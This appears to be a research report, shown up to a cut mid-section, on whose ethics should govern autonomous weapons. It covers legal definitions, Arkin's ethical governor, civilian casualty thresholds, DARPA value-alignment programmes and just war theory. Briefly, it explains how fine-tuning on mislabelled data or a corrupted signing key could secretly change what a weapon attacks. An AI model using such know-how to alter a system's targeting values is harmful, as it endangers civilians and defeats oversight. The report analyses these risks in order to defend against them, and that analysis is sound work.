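# Whose ethics should govern autonomous weapons, and how to stop those values being altered

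## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the software inside them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had simple ones for decades, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Cheap drones and better image recognition have since given some of this ability to weapons that attack vehicles and people.

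Every autonomous weapon follows rules, thresholds and trained judgments that people settled in advance. These determine what it will attack, how much harm to others is acceptable, and when it holds fire. This report calls them the weapon's values, although the weapon does not care about anything. Soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and AI companies disagree about what these values should be and who may set them, and engineers must also stop anyone from secretly changing them afterwards.

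### What counts as autonomous

States had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, many people borrowed one from the US Department of Defense, which first issued its Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 wording was "a human operator", but dropping "human" changes little because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

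The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to uphold the laws of war, uses a test that sounds almost the same. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC looks for autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", meaning that the weapon can search for, identify, select and attack a target without human intervention.

The American directive leaves out mines, cyber weapons and unguided munitions, while the ICRC's definition covers any weapon system that meets its criteria. The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile sent against a particular column of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, but a drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.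 A semi-autonomous weapon may still find targets, rank them and time the shot, provided a person decides which to engage.

The word "intended" matters because the US military fields some weapons that are capable of full autonomy but counts them as semi-autonomous by policy alone (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). The military could take the human out of the operation of those weapons by changing the policy, without building new ones.

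A different complaint is that people apply the definition to the wrong object. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the definition should also cover the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once. This seems right on the directive's own test, because if that software picks the target, examining only the drone misses where the choice is made. But CSIS would also include any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would cover a program that only sorts photographs for an analyst, even though it doesn't select or engage targets.

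### What people still do

The Phalanx gun, which many warships carry to defend against missiles, is an old and fairly uncontroversial autonomous weapon. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires on targets by itself while the crew watches and can stop it. The ICRC counts such defences, along with some loitering munitions (which circle an area until a target appears), among the few existing weapons that meet its definition of an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense exempts supervised defensive systems from its special senior review if they fire on objects, not people, to stop sudden or massed attacks.

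With Ukraine's small strike drones, by contrast, a person chooses what to hit, although software for recognising targets and navigating is already routine. CSIS counts three to six people in the crew for each drone: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

Russia's V2U drone is hard to classify. CSIS calls it fully autonomous, but says in one place that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia is closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These last two claims can hardly both be true. Russia seems to have gone furthest in removing the operator after launch, but it is unclear how much is still decided before launch.

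The pressure for more autonomy comes from jamming. Most drones need a constant radio link, and when the enemy cuts it they drift off or fall. According to CSIS, drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war, so a drone that can complete a strike without a link is very valuable.

The Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that "appropriate" is not defined. The objection is fair, because the standard doesn't settle how much human involvement is enough. A crew watching a defensive gun and a commander approving each strike could both meet it.

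### The law, the orders and the review

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customs that limit how wars are fought. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

- **Distinction:** attackers must aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects.
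- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.
- **Precautions:** attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

These duties fall on people, and the ICRC insists that nobody can transfer them to a machine or an algorithm. They are also hard to express as software settings, because no treaty gives a number for "excessive" civilian harm. Whoever programs a limit has to choose that number or leave the judgment to a person.

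Where no treaty covers a case, the Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience." The clause first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. Lawyers disagree about whether it is a binding test for weapons or only an ethical guide.

Rules of engagement are a state's own orders on when its military may use force. They cannot permit what the law forbids, but they are often stricter. A government might let its pilots fire only after the enemy does, or require a general to approve any strike near a hospital, and it may do so for diplomatic as well as legal reasons. Such orders can change in the middle of a campaign. For an autonomous weapon, someone has to translate them into instructions a machine can execute, such as a boundary on a map, a time limit or a list of permitted targets. The US Department of Defense requires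 its weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off or get further input from an operator.

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must also determine, before fielding it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself, and Article 36 does not require outside inspection or publication of the result. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. The Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding, and modifications must be reviewed too. Autonomous weapons outside the exempt classes also need approval from three senior officials at both stages. The deputy secretary can waive the senior officials'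 approval in cases of "urgent military need".

A legal review suits a weapon that stays the same, such as a missile with a fixed seeker, but a weapon with retrained software may no longer be the weapon that was reviewed. Under US policy, an approved weapon goes back to the senior officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved. Whoever decides whether a difference is substantial needs to know what is in the software.

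### The software

Many newer weapons contain a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of a programmer's instructions. A model that recognises vehicles, for example, receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies these by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer produces scores, such as 0.91 for "tank" and 0.06 for "tractor".

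The multipliers are the main part of the model's weights. In training, engineers show the model many labelled pictures, compute an error L that is large when the scores are wrong, and nudge each weight w in the direction that makes the error smaller:

w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows. After many steps, the scores are mostly right. The result is a file of numbers, perhaps a few million for a small recogniser and hundreds of billions for a large language model. Reading the file directly is close to useless, because no one can identify the number that keeps ambulances safe.

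Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights, usually with far fewer examples. An army might fine-tune its recogniser on pictures of snow before winter. The same procedure, with ambulances labelled as troop carriers, would produce a weapon that attacks ambulances, and the new weights file could have the same size and format as the old one.

The model runs inside ordinary code that contains hand-written rules, such as "if the tank score is below 0.9, do not fire", which a programmer can read. For each operation, a crew also loads mission data: maps, boundaries, time limits, catalogues of enemy vehicles or radar signals, and lists of protected sites. If the map is wrong, the weapon can hit a hospital even if the model makes no mistakes.

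Some of the software may be outside the weapon. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers. It now combines civilian reports with feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, and connects a force that uses around 400 types of drone. A change to Delta could affect many weapons at once.

Updates can replace any of these parts after the weapon enters service. The Department of Defense requires tests after software changes to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Both requirements are sensible, but anyone who gains the engineers' access can also corrupt the weapon quickly.

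Two cryptographic tools help people establish which version of the software they have. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Changing one weight among a billion produces a completely different fingerprint, and the function's designers intended it to be infeasible to construct another file with the same one. But a hash by itself doesn't protect against an intruder who can replace both the file and the published fingerprint, because the two will still match.

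To create a digital signature, the signer uses a secret private key to compute a short string from a file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the string fits the file, but cannot produce a valid string for a different file. Engineers can therefore build a weapon to reject every unsigned update. This protection works as long as the private key stays secret and nobody swaps the public key inside the weapon. The signature proves only that the holder of the private key approved this exact file, so a careless or corrupt official can still sign a bad one.

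### Whose hands it passes through

The developer trains the model, writes the rules and often supplies the updates. The defence ministry sets the requirements, tests the product and approves it. A commander decides where and under what orders the weapon operates, and an operator switches it on and may be able to stop it. A maintainer, who may be a contractor, installs new software and can open the machine. If the buyer is another country, the selling state can refuse the sale and may later withhold updates or mission data the buyer needs.

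American policy covers several of these parties. The Department of Defense's senior regional and functional commanders must get specific approval before modifying weapons to operate outside the exempt classes. The department also requires "anti-tamper mechanisms" and puts foreign sales through a separate security process. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, goes further. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a reseller of software to government, agencies must guarantee, by contract or otherwise, that neither a supplier nor an enemy can switch off, weaken or alter a system in service unless the federal government knows of it and agrees. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that commanders at every level remain personally accountable for their obligations under the memorandum. As summarised, the guarantee does not protect against changes that the government itself approves.

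### Why the matter presses now

To speed all of this up, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to be led by a four-star officer. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component. *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (Xinhua, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $74 billion requested for drones and counter-drone technology, as part of an effort to triple spending on autonomous warfare.

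The command does not exist yet. A November 30 memo sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for nominating a commander and October 1, 2027 for initial operations. The reporter Brandi Vincent obtained the memo for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo's two signatories wrote that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass it.

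*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes Hegseth's plan for the command to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Engineers and entrepreneurs would work alongside frontline units in fast cycles, and decisions and money would move closer to the front. This makes military sense because an enemy who changes his jamming every few weeks will beat a weapon that is updated once a year. But it probably means more people making more changes to what weapons attack, with less time to examine each one.

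The rules are also changing. According to Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, NSPM-11 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that, and governments had scheduled talks in Geneva for November 16–20 on a possible international instrument. None of this settles whose moral principles should determine what an autonomous weapon attacks, how much harm it may do to others, and when it holds fire. It also leaves open who can change those principles once they are inside the weapon.

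## Where a weapon's values are set

A weapon's values can be set through rules, settings, training or orders that don't look like moral principles. Suppose an armed drone flies past a bus without attacking. A programmer may have written a rule against attacking buses. The drone may have estimated more civilian deaths than its settings allow. Training may have made its recogniser very likely to classify buses as civilian. Or a commander may have ordered the drone to stay on the other side of the river. The bus survives in each case, but who made the choice and who could reverse it vary from case to case.

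A weapon's values can be set in explicit rules, numerical thresholds, trained dispositions (tendencies a model acquires in training), and orders or contracts outside the machine. A real weapon would probably combine all four.

### Rules: Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to turn the law of armed conflict into explicit rules. With US Army funding, Arkin and colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor" in 2009. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the controls that carry it out, and it blocks attacks that would break the rules.

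In Arkin's notation, ρ is a response that the control software proposes, P is the set of all possible responses, and P_l-unethical is the subset of P that contains every unethical lethal response. The weapon must never carry out a ρ that belongs to P_l-unethical. When the software proposes one, the governor replaces it with the null response, so the weapon does not attack.

The governor sorts responses using a set of constraints, C. The prohibitions, C_forbidden, come from the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement. One of them applies when the weapon has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The obligations, C_obligate, come from the rules of engagement and describe what the mission requires the weapon to attack, such as enemy convoys. The governor handles a proposed attack in five steps.

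1. The recognition software gives each object a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty λ. If λ is below a threshold τ, which someone sets before the mission, the weapon may not engage.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It tests every active prohibition against those statements. If any prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason.
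4. It looks for an obligation that applies. If there is none, the weapon does not fire, because Arkin wanted it to attack only when its orders require an attack.
5. A collateral damage estimator tries different weapons and release points, discards those that would violate a prohibition, and picks the one that does the least harm. If that harm is still too great for the importance of the target, the governor suppresses the attack.

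For the last step, the prototype rated military necessity from 1 to 5 and collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. A necessity rating of 1 justified no collateral damage, 2 justified low damage, 3 or 4 medium, and 5 high. The designers called these values purely hypothetical.

In one simulated test of the governor, an aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor suppressed the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

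The prototype showed that software can apply such rules, block an attack and report why. Its designers assumed accurate identification, so it did not show that a weapon can tell a fighter from a mourner. They also did not compare the governor with human soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin calls the work "very preliminary" and lists target discrimination and translating law into usable code among the unsolved problems.

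Arkin hopes machines could behave better than human troops, largely because of how badly troops behave. In a 2006 US Army survey that Arkin cites, 17 percent of soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and just under 10 percent reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Machines do not seek revenge, but a small change to the code can turn an "ethical" robot into a harmful one.

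In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan handle disagreement between the operator and the governor by combining their decisions with a logical "exclusive or", so that an override always reverses the governor's setting.

| Governor's setting | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
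| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack immediately. Authorizing a forbidden attack requires codes from two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior, and the operator must first acknowledge each prohibition that applies. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to omit the power to authorize forbidden attacks, so that the system can only err by not firing.

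That seems right, and the "exclusive or" is another reason. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator uses the override to stop it. If an ambulance then drives into view, the governor switches to "do not fire", but an override still in force would reverse this to "can fire". The two-person rule might catch the error, but separate commands for stopping and releasing an attack would prevent it.

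### Thresholds: how many civilians

American commanders have used a number called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If planners expect a strike to kill more civilians than this, it can still go ahead, but only if someone more senior approves it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq the number was 30, and strikes above it needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them.

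Israel's military changed its limits on endangering civilians on October 7, 2023, the day of the Hamas attack. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, describes an order that took effect at once and let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. The military also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could put at risk each day, according to a Reuters article in Dawn that summarized the investigation. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped select and vet targets. Country News reported that the military acknowledged its rules had changed but said its methods had consistently been lawful.

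Suppose an autonomous weapon estimates that its attack will kill six civilians. Its code contains one relevant instruction, which is to continue if expected civilian deaths are no higher than the limit and otherwise hold fire. The number chosen as the limit therefore determines whether the weapon attacks.

- With a limit of 5, the weapon holds fire, because 6 > 5.
- With a limit of 20, the weapon attacks, because 6 ≤ 20.

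The code, the model weights and the camera image are identical. If the limit is in a separate settings file, the program's hash is identical too.

Neither limit is a test of proportionality, because neither depends on the military advantage. Killing six civilians to kill one sentry is very likely excessive, even though six is well below 20, while killing six to destroy a missile launcher about to fire on a city may not be, even though six is above 5. Arkin's table does take the target's importance into account, but somebody still has to rate the target and fill in the table.

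A limit on each strike also does not limit the total number of civilians killed in a campaign. Ten attacks like this one would kill an expected 60 civilians without any of them exceeding the limit of 20, which is why the loss of Israel's daily limit matters. The figure of six deaths per attack is only an average, and could mean either that six people will almost certainly die or that there is a one-in-ten chance of killing 60.

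Whoever produces the estimate has as much power as whoever sets the limit. If a more optimistic method gives 4 instead of 6, the attack passes even the stricter limit. This was a concern in Gaza, where the military relied on contested methods to assess the risk to civilians, according to the investigation described in JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*.

### Orders and contracts

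The Israeli limit was an order, so changing it required no engineering. With an autonomous weapon, the person who enters the new number might not be the one who chose it. Arkin and colleagues therefore hold responsible both the person who writes the rules of engagement and the person who translates them for the machine. Contracts can also matter, since an AI company's usage policy may forbid customers from using a model for targeting, even if the model is good at it.

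### Trained dispositions: In the Moment

A language model has tendencies that nobody wrote down as rules. The most detailed public research on steering these tendencies for life-and-death military decisions is about medicine. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the In the Moment programme to find out whether people will delegate hard decisions to software that decides as they would. Its main test case is battlefield triage, in which a medic with too few supplies must choose whom to treat first.

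DARPA (2022) planned to give difficult scenarios to trusted people, measure the attributes that shaped their choices, and compare those people with an algorithm given the same scenarios. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios written around six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", a preference for patients who behaved well. Each scenario offers choices that reflect a high or low level of an attribute.

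They described the attribute and the level they wanted in the instructions that accompany each question, without retraining the models. They then sampled five answers with the instructions for the desired level and five with the instructions for the opposite level. They counted the first group as votes for a choice and the second as votes against it, and selected the winner.

Without instructions, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the largest model tested, split almost evenly between high and low choices. With instructions and voting, it made the desired choice 83 percent of the time when the target was high and 86 percent when it was low. The smaller Falcon model did so 47 and 49 percent of the time under the same procedure. The same written values had a large effect in one model and almost none in the other, so someone who checks only the instructions can't tell how much they will affect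 a model's choices.

Later versions made the adjustment continuous. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the target for each attribute is a number between zero and one. The language model only rates how strongly each option expresses the attribute, and ordinary arithmetic then selects the option closest to the target, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, a software company that worked on the programme. Suppose an attacker and his victim are both wounded. For "merit focus", or favouring patients who are not to blame, the model might rate treating the victim first at 0.8 and the attacker first at 0.1. A target of 0.9 would select the victim, because 0.8 is the closer rating, and lowering the target to 0.2 would select the attacker.

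With no target, the model relies on its training. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a scenario in which the more seriously injured of two people is a thief. The unadjusted model treated the thief first, citing the severity of the injuries.

In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) examine whether people trust software that shares their priorities. An early trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics found no significant link between this alignment and trust. After the researchers revised the scenarios, a link appeared for the priority on saving the most lives, but not for the priority on patients' later quality of life. They then changed how they scored these attributes, recalculated the same results and found a link for both. This is weaker evidence than a new trial would be, because they already knew how the first scoring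 had turned out.

The newer results are better. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff on four attributes. When they had to choose, participants delegated to the aligned software over the unadjusted version 85 percent of the time. But the correlation between alignment and trust was only about 0.22, so alignment accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, ran similar trials in October 2025. According to its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics learned only afterwards that they had been judging an AI. Dstl had published no results when it described the trials in March 2026.

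These experiments measure whether software matches a person, and people can have bad priorities. One of the four attributes, "affiliation focus", is the tendency to favour patients from one's own unit. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. Software set to a high affiliation or merit focus could therefore break the law even if it copied a medic perfectly and the medic trusted it.

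Cohn and colleagues think their methods would also apply to rules of engagement. This is plausible, because a dial for "accept risk to civilians" would work like a dial for merit focus. But the programme has not tested the methods on targeting, and its second phase moved to cyber defence instead.

### ASIMOV: grading a weapon's ethics

DARPA has a separate programme on weapons, ASIMOV, which pays seven contractors to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon would handle it. The programme does not build weapons or write their software. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA (2024) defines the programme's "military operational values" as the principles and standards that guide military personnel in operations, and makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part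 of them.

Arkin returned to the subject under this programme in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written with Wagner and colleagues. The paper proposes grading a weapon with a number for legal compliance and optional letters for ethics beyond the law. A 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, a 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that minimum. It is unclear what a 20 percent improvement in lawfulness would mean. An A would mean that the weapon deliberately reduces civilian harm further than the law requires, and a B that it avoids dishonourable attacks. The paper reuses the example of the convoy, the hospital and the taxi but reports no trial of the grades.

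Kitware (2024) announced a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract for an ethical benchmark, and its researchers helped write *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which presents such a benchmark and was funded by DARPA. *REBAR* starts from five principles that a Pentagon advisory board recommended (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and breaks them down into 135 things that a simulator can observe. Each observation has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on conditions such as fog, rain and altitude.

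Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. It classified vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near civilian bystanders when it should not have, even in easy conditions, and they concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. This is not surprising, because the conditions they list for engaging a target concern how certain the drone's identification is, not who is standing nearby.

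Oddly, a system can raise its score under this method by failing its easiest observation. Each passed observation scores its difficulty, failed ones are dropped, and the overall score for a run is the lowest score that remains. A separate "confidence" figure gives the share of observations passed. In the worked example, the system passes three observations with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, so it scores 30 with 100 percent confidence. In the next run it fails the easiest of the three, and its score rises to 50 while confidence falls to about 66 percent. The two numbers are informative together, but an official who sees only the score would prefer the worse run.

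Any such measurement must weigh one value against another. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to calculate the weights automatically when a commander runs huge numbers of simulations. (Their university, New South Wales, is also an ASIMOV contractor.) People would design the measures beforehand and choose among the final options, but in between, an attribute's weight would depend on how much it varies across scenarios. They accept that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should count for less.

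That may be a sensible way to find out which measure separates the options, but it is a poor guide to what matters. Their first formula does not even do what they want. They argue that an attribute should not get a high weight if its variance is similar for every course of action. The formula bases weight on entropy, which is highest when the variances are equal:

E(r) = −Σ p(i,r) log₂ p(i,r)

Here p(i,r) is the share of attribute r's total variance that belongs to course of action i. With two courses of action, an attribute whose variance is split 50–50 has an entropy of 1, and one whose variance is split 95–5 has an entropy of about 0.29. The formula would give the first attribute 78 percent of the weight and the second 22 percent, the reverse of the intended weighting.

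### Can rules capture proportionality?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that no such repair would be enough. They think moral judgment cannot be codified, meaning that no list of rules would let someone without moral understanding reach the right answer in every situation. Proportionality is a good example because it requires comparing things with no common unit, such as six lives and a bridge, and the value of the bridge depends on the rest of the war.

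Arkin's table seems to support them. It produces an answer only after a person has decided, before the software runs, that the convoy rates 2 and that "low" damage is acceptable for a 2.

One reply is that a rule can be useful without capturing all of morality. "Never attack within 500 metres of a hospital" will forbid some lawful attacks, but applying it requires no theory of proportionality, and its mistakes mostly spare people. Another reply is that a trained model does not work from a list of rules, so it could in principle learn a judgment that nobody can write down. But the training examples need labels, and experts disagree about how to label the hard cases. Hu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by designing scenarios in which the link between a choice and an attribute would be obvious to people.

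Armies already use crude numbers, such as the American limit of 30, but under that limit the hard cases go to a person. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot refer a case to anyone, so it must either hold fire or treat the number as the answer. The objection therefore succeeds against a weapon that must judge proportionality by itself in unpredictable places. It is much weaker against a naval gun that fires only at incoming missiles, because people can make the judgment in advance and it will probably still be right when the gun fires.

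### Does a machine have values at all?

George Lucas, a philosopher of military ethics, objects to the idea of machine morality. He argues that a machine has no intentions and cannot be good or bad, so engineers should aim for safe and reliable products, and moral responsibility stays with people. Lucas is right that the weapon is not a moral agent, but little in Arkin's design requires it to be one. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot.

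But people other than the makers can also set a weapon's values. The limit of 20 came from a military order, and a medic's own choices could set the target for merit focus. Some tendencies may come from nobody in particular. The uninstructed Falcon model made the "high" choice 61 percent of the time, and there is no sign that its developers had decided how it should treat wounded soldiers. If people look only for the maker's intentions, they will miss behaviour that nobody intended. It makes more sense to ask what the weapon will do, who decided that, and who could have known.

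### Good values and bad information: Minab

Even a weapon with excellent values can act only on the information available to it. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven, AI targeting software from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The causes are in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive,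 Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision. If a human did make the final decision, Minab was not an attack by an autonomous weapon.

It is still a useful test. Suppose outdated intelligence was the cause, and Arkin's governor had received the same information. The database lists the target as a military building, not a school, so no prohibition applies. The estimator counts no children, so expected civilian deaths are close to zero, within a limit of 20, 5 or even 1. The children die even though every rule works as its designers intended. If officers instead ignored warnings, better information was available, and the remedy would be to make someone act on a warning before the strike goes ahead.

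Some of this is still a question of values. Somebody has to decide how old a satellite image may be before the weapon must hold fire, and a stricter limit lets more real targets escape. But even the strictest limit does not help if the database gives the image the wrong date.

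## Rival ethical frameworks and what each would have the weapon do

Suppose an invading army's drone has accurate information but has lost contact with its operators. It finds an ammunition truck in a village, guarded by four of the defending state's conscripts. If the drone fires, the explosion will kill the conscripts and, by the drone's best estimate, six civilians in nearby houses.

Whether an autonomous weapon should fire depends on the ethical framework behind its settings. The main frameworks give different answers and require different facts, some of which no machine could find out by itself.

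### Soldiers as equals

Under the law of armed conflict, the truck is a military objective and its guards are combatants, so both are lawful targets. This is true even though the guards' government forced them to serve and the drone's owner started the war. The only legal obstacle is the risk to civilians. Whether their deaths would be proportionate depends on the military advantage of destroying the truck, and feasible precautions might include waiting for the truck to leave the village.

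A drone could get some of the facts it needs by recognising the truck, counting the people in the open and checking a list of protected sites. The military advantage is much harder to judge, because the truck matters far more if its shells will reach the front tonight than if they are going to a depot. The commander might know where the shells are going, but the drone can't check with the commander.

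The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gives the best-known moral defence of these rules in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, notes that besides distinction and proportionality, Walzer defends the equality of combatants, which means that combatants who follow these rules fight permissibly whatever their side's cause.

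This equality is surprising because it lets an aggressor's soldiers kill people who are defending their homes. Walzer argues that ordinary soldiers on both sides are "poor sods, just like me", caught in a war they did not start. In his view, the leaders who start an unjust war are criminals but their soldiers are not, so soldiers may kill one another "without regard to which side they are on".

Civilians are not part of this arrangement. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) lists five conditions that Walzer sets for killing them. The attacker must not intend the deaths, must only foresee them, and must not use them as a means to a good end. The deaths must be proportionate, and the attacker must take "due care". Attacking the truck meets the first three conditions, since the invaders would want to destroy it even if the houses were empty. Proportionality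 is as uncertain as it was under the law.

Due care applies differently to a drone than to a pilot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, soldiers must reduce the danger to civilians until doing more would demand too much of the soldiers. A pilot who circles a village for an hour may get shot down, which is a reason to fire early. A drone has no crew, so by waiting the invaders would lose only the drone or the chance to hit the truck. On Walzer's principles, the drone should probably wait if it can, and may fire if it can't and six deaths are not excessive.

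### Whose cause is just

Jeff McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, rejects the equality of soldiers, and his view is the leading example of revisionist just war theory. He begins with Walzer's example of a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun. The robber can't plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. Walzer thinks soldiers are different because their governments coerce and deceive them. McMahan replies that coercion and deception may excuse an aggressor's soldier from punishment, but they don't make it permissible for him to kill.

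He also thinks that an aggressor's attacks can hardly ever be proportionate. The usual test compares the harm of an attack with its contribution to victory. But a contribution to victory is only worth something if the victory is. In symbols, if a strike raises the chance of winning by Δp and the victory has moral value V, then:

good done by the strike = Δp × V

In a war of conquest, V is negative. The more a strike helps the invaders, the worse it is, so there is no benefit to weigh against ten deaths. McMahan asks how a Nazi soldier could weigh the people he kills against a Nazi victory.

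So the invader's drone should hold fire, though McMahan allows an exception for stopping an atrocity. If the defenders were about to fire the shells at civilians, the invaders could have a just aim in destroying the shells, provided they could not prevent the atrocity by ending their own war.

The answer changes if the drone belongs to the defenders and the conscripts to the invaders. McMahan holds that people become liable to attack when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, and that this responsibility comes in degrees. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Republican Guard were well-paid volunteers, while many other Iraqi soldiers were conscripts whose government had threatened their families. McMahan thinks the coalition could use whatever force was necessary against the Guard, but may have had to accept more risk to its own troops to spare the conscripts. A defender's drone could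 therefore attack the truck, but should take extra care to spare the conscripts guarding it, for instance by waiting until they walk away.

A machine cannot obtain most of the facts this theory requires. A drone might infer from a unit's markings that its soldiers are conscripts, but no sensor can detect whether a side's cause is just. Somebody could enter that judgment as a setting before the war, but an invading government would enter that its own cause was just.

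McMahan's principle implies that some civilians are legitimate targets, such as the executives of the United Fruit Company, who persuaded the US government to organise a coup in Guatemala in 1954. He adds that attackers can rarely tell which civilians are responsible and should presume that civilians are innocent. A further danger is that a government with a large database and a fleet of drones might believe it can identify the responsible civilians and target them.

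The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a position between the two. Killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, even innocent soldiers, partly because soldiers wear uniforms to draw fire away from civilians. Killing an innocent soldier to protect one's own people can therefore sometimes be the lesser evil, even for the side in the wrong. This might permit the invader's drone to fire if the shells were about to kill many of the invader's soldiers. The case is weaker for killing conscripts, who may never have agreed to draw anyone's fire. The entry still concludes that much of the killing by soldiers on the wrong side is wrong.

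### Counting the results

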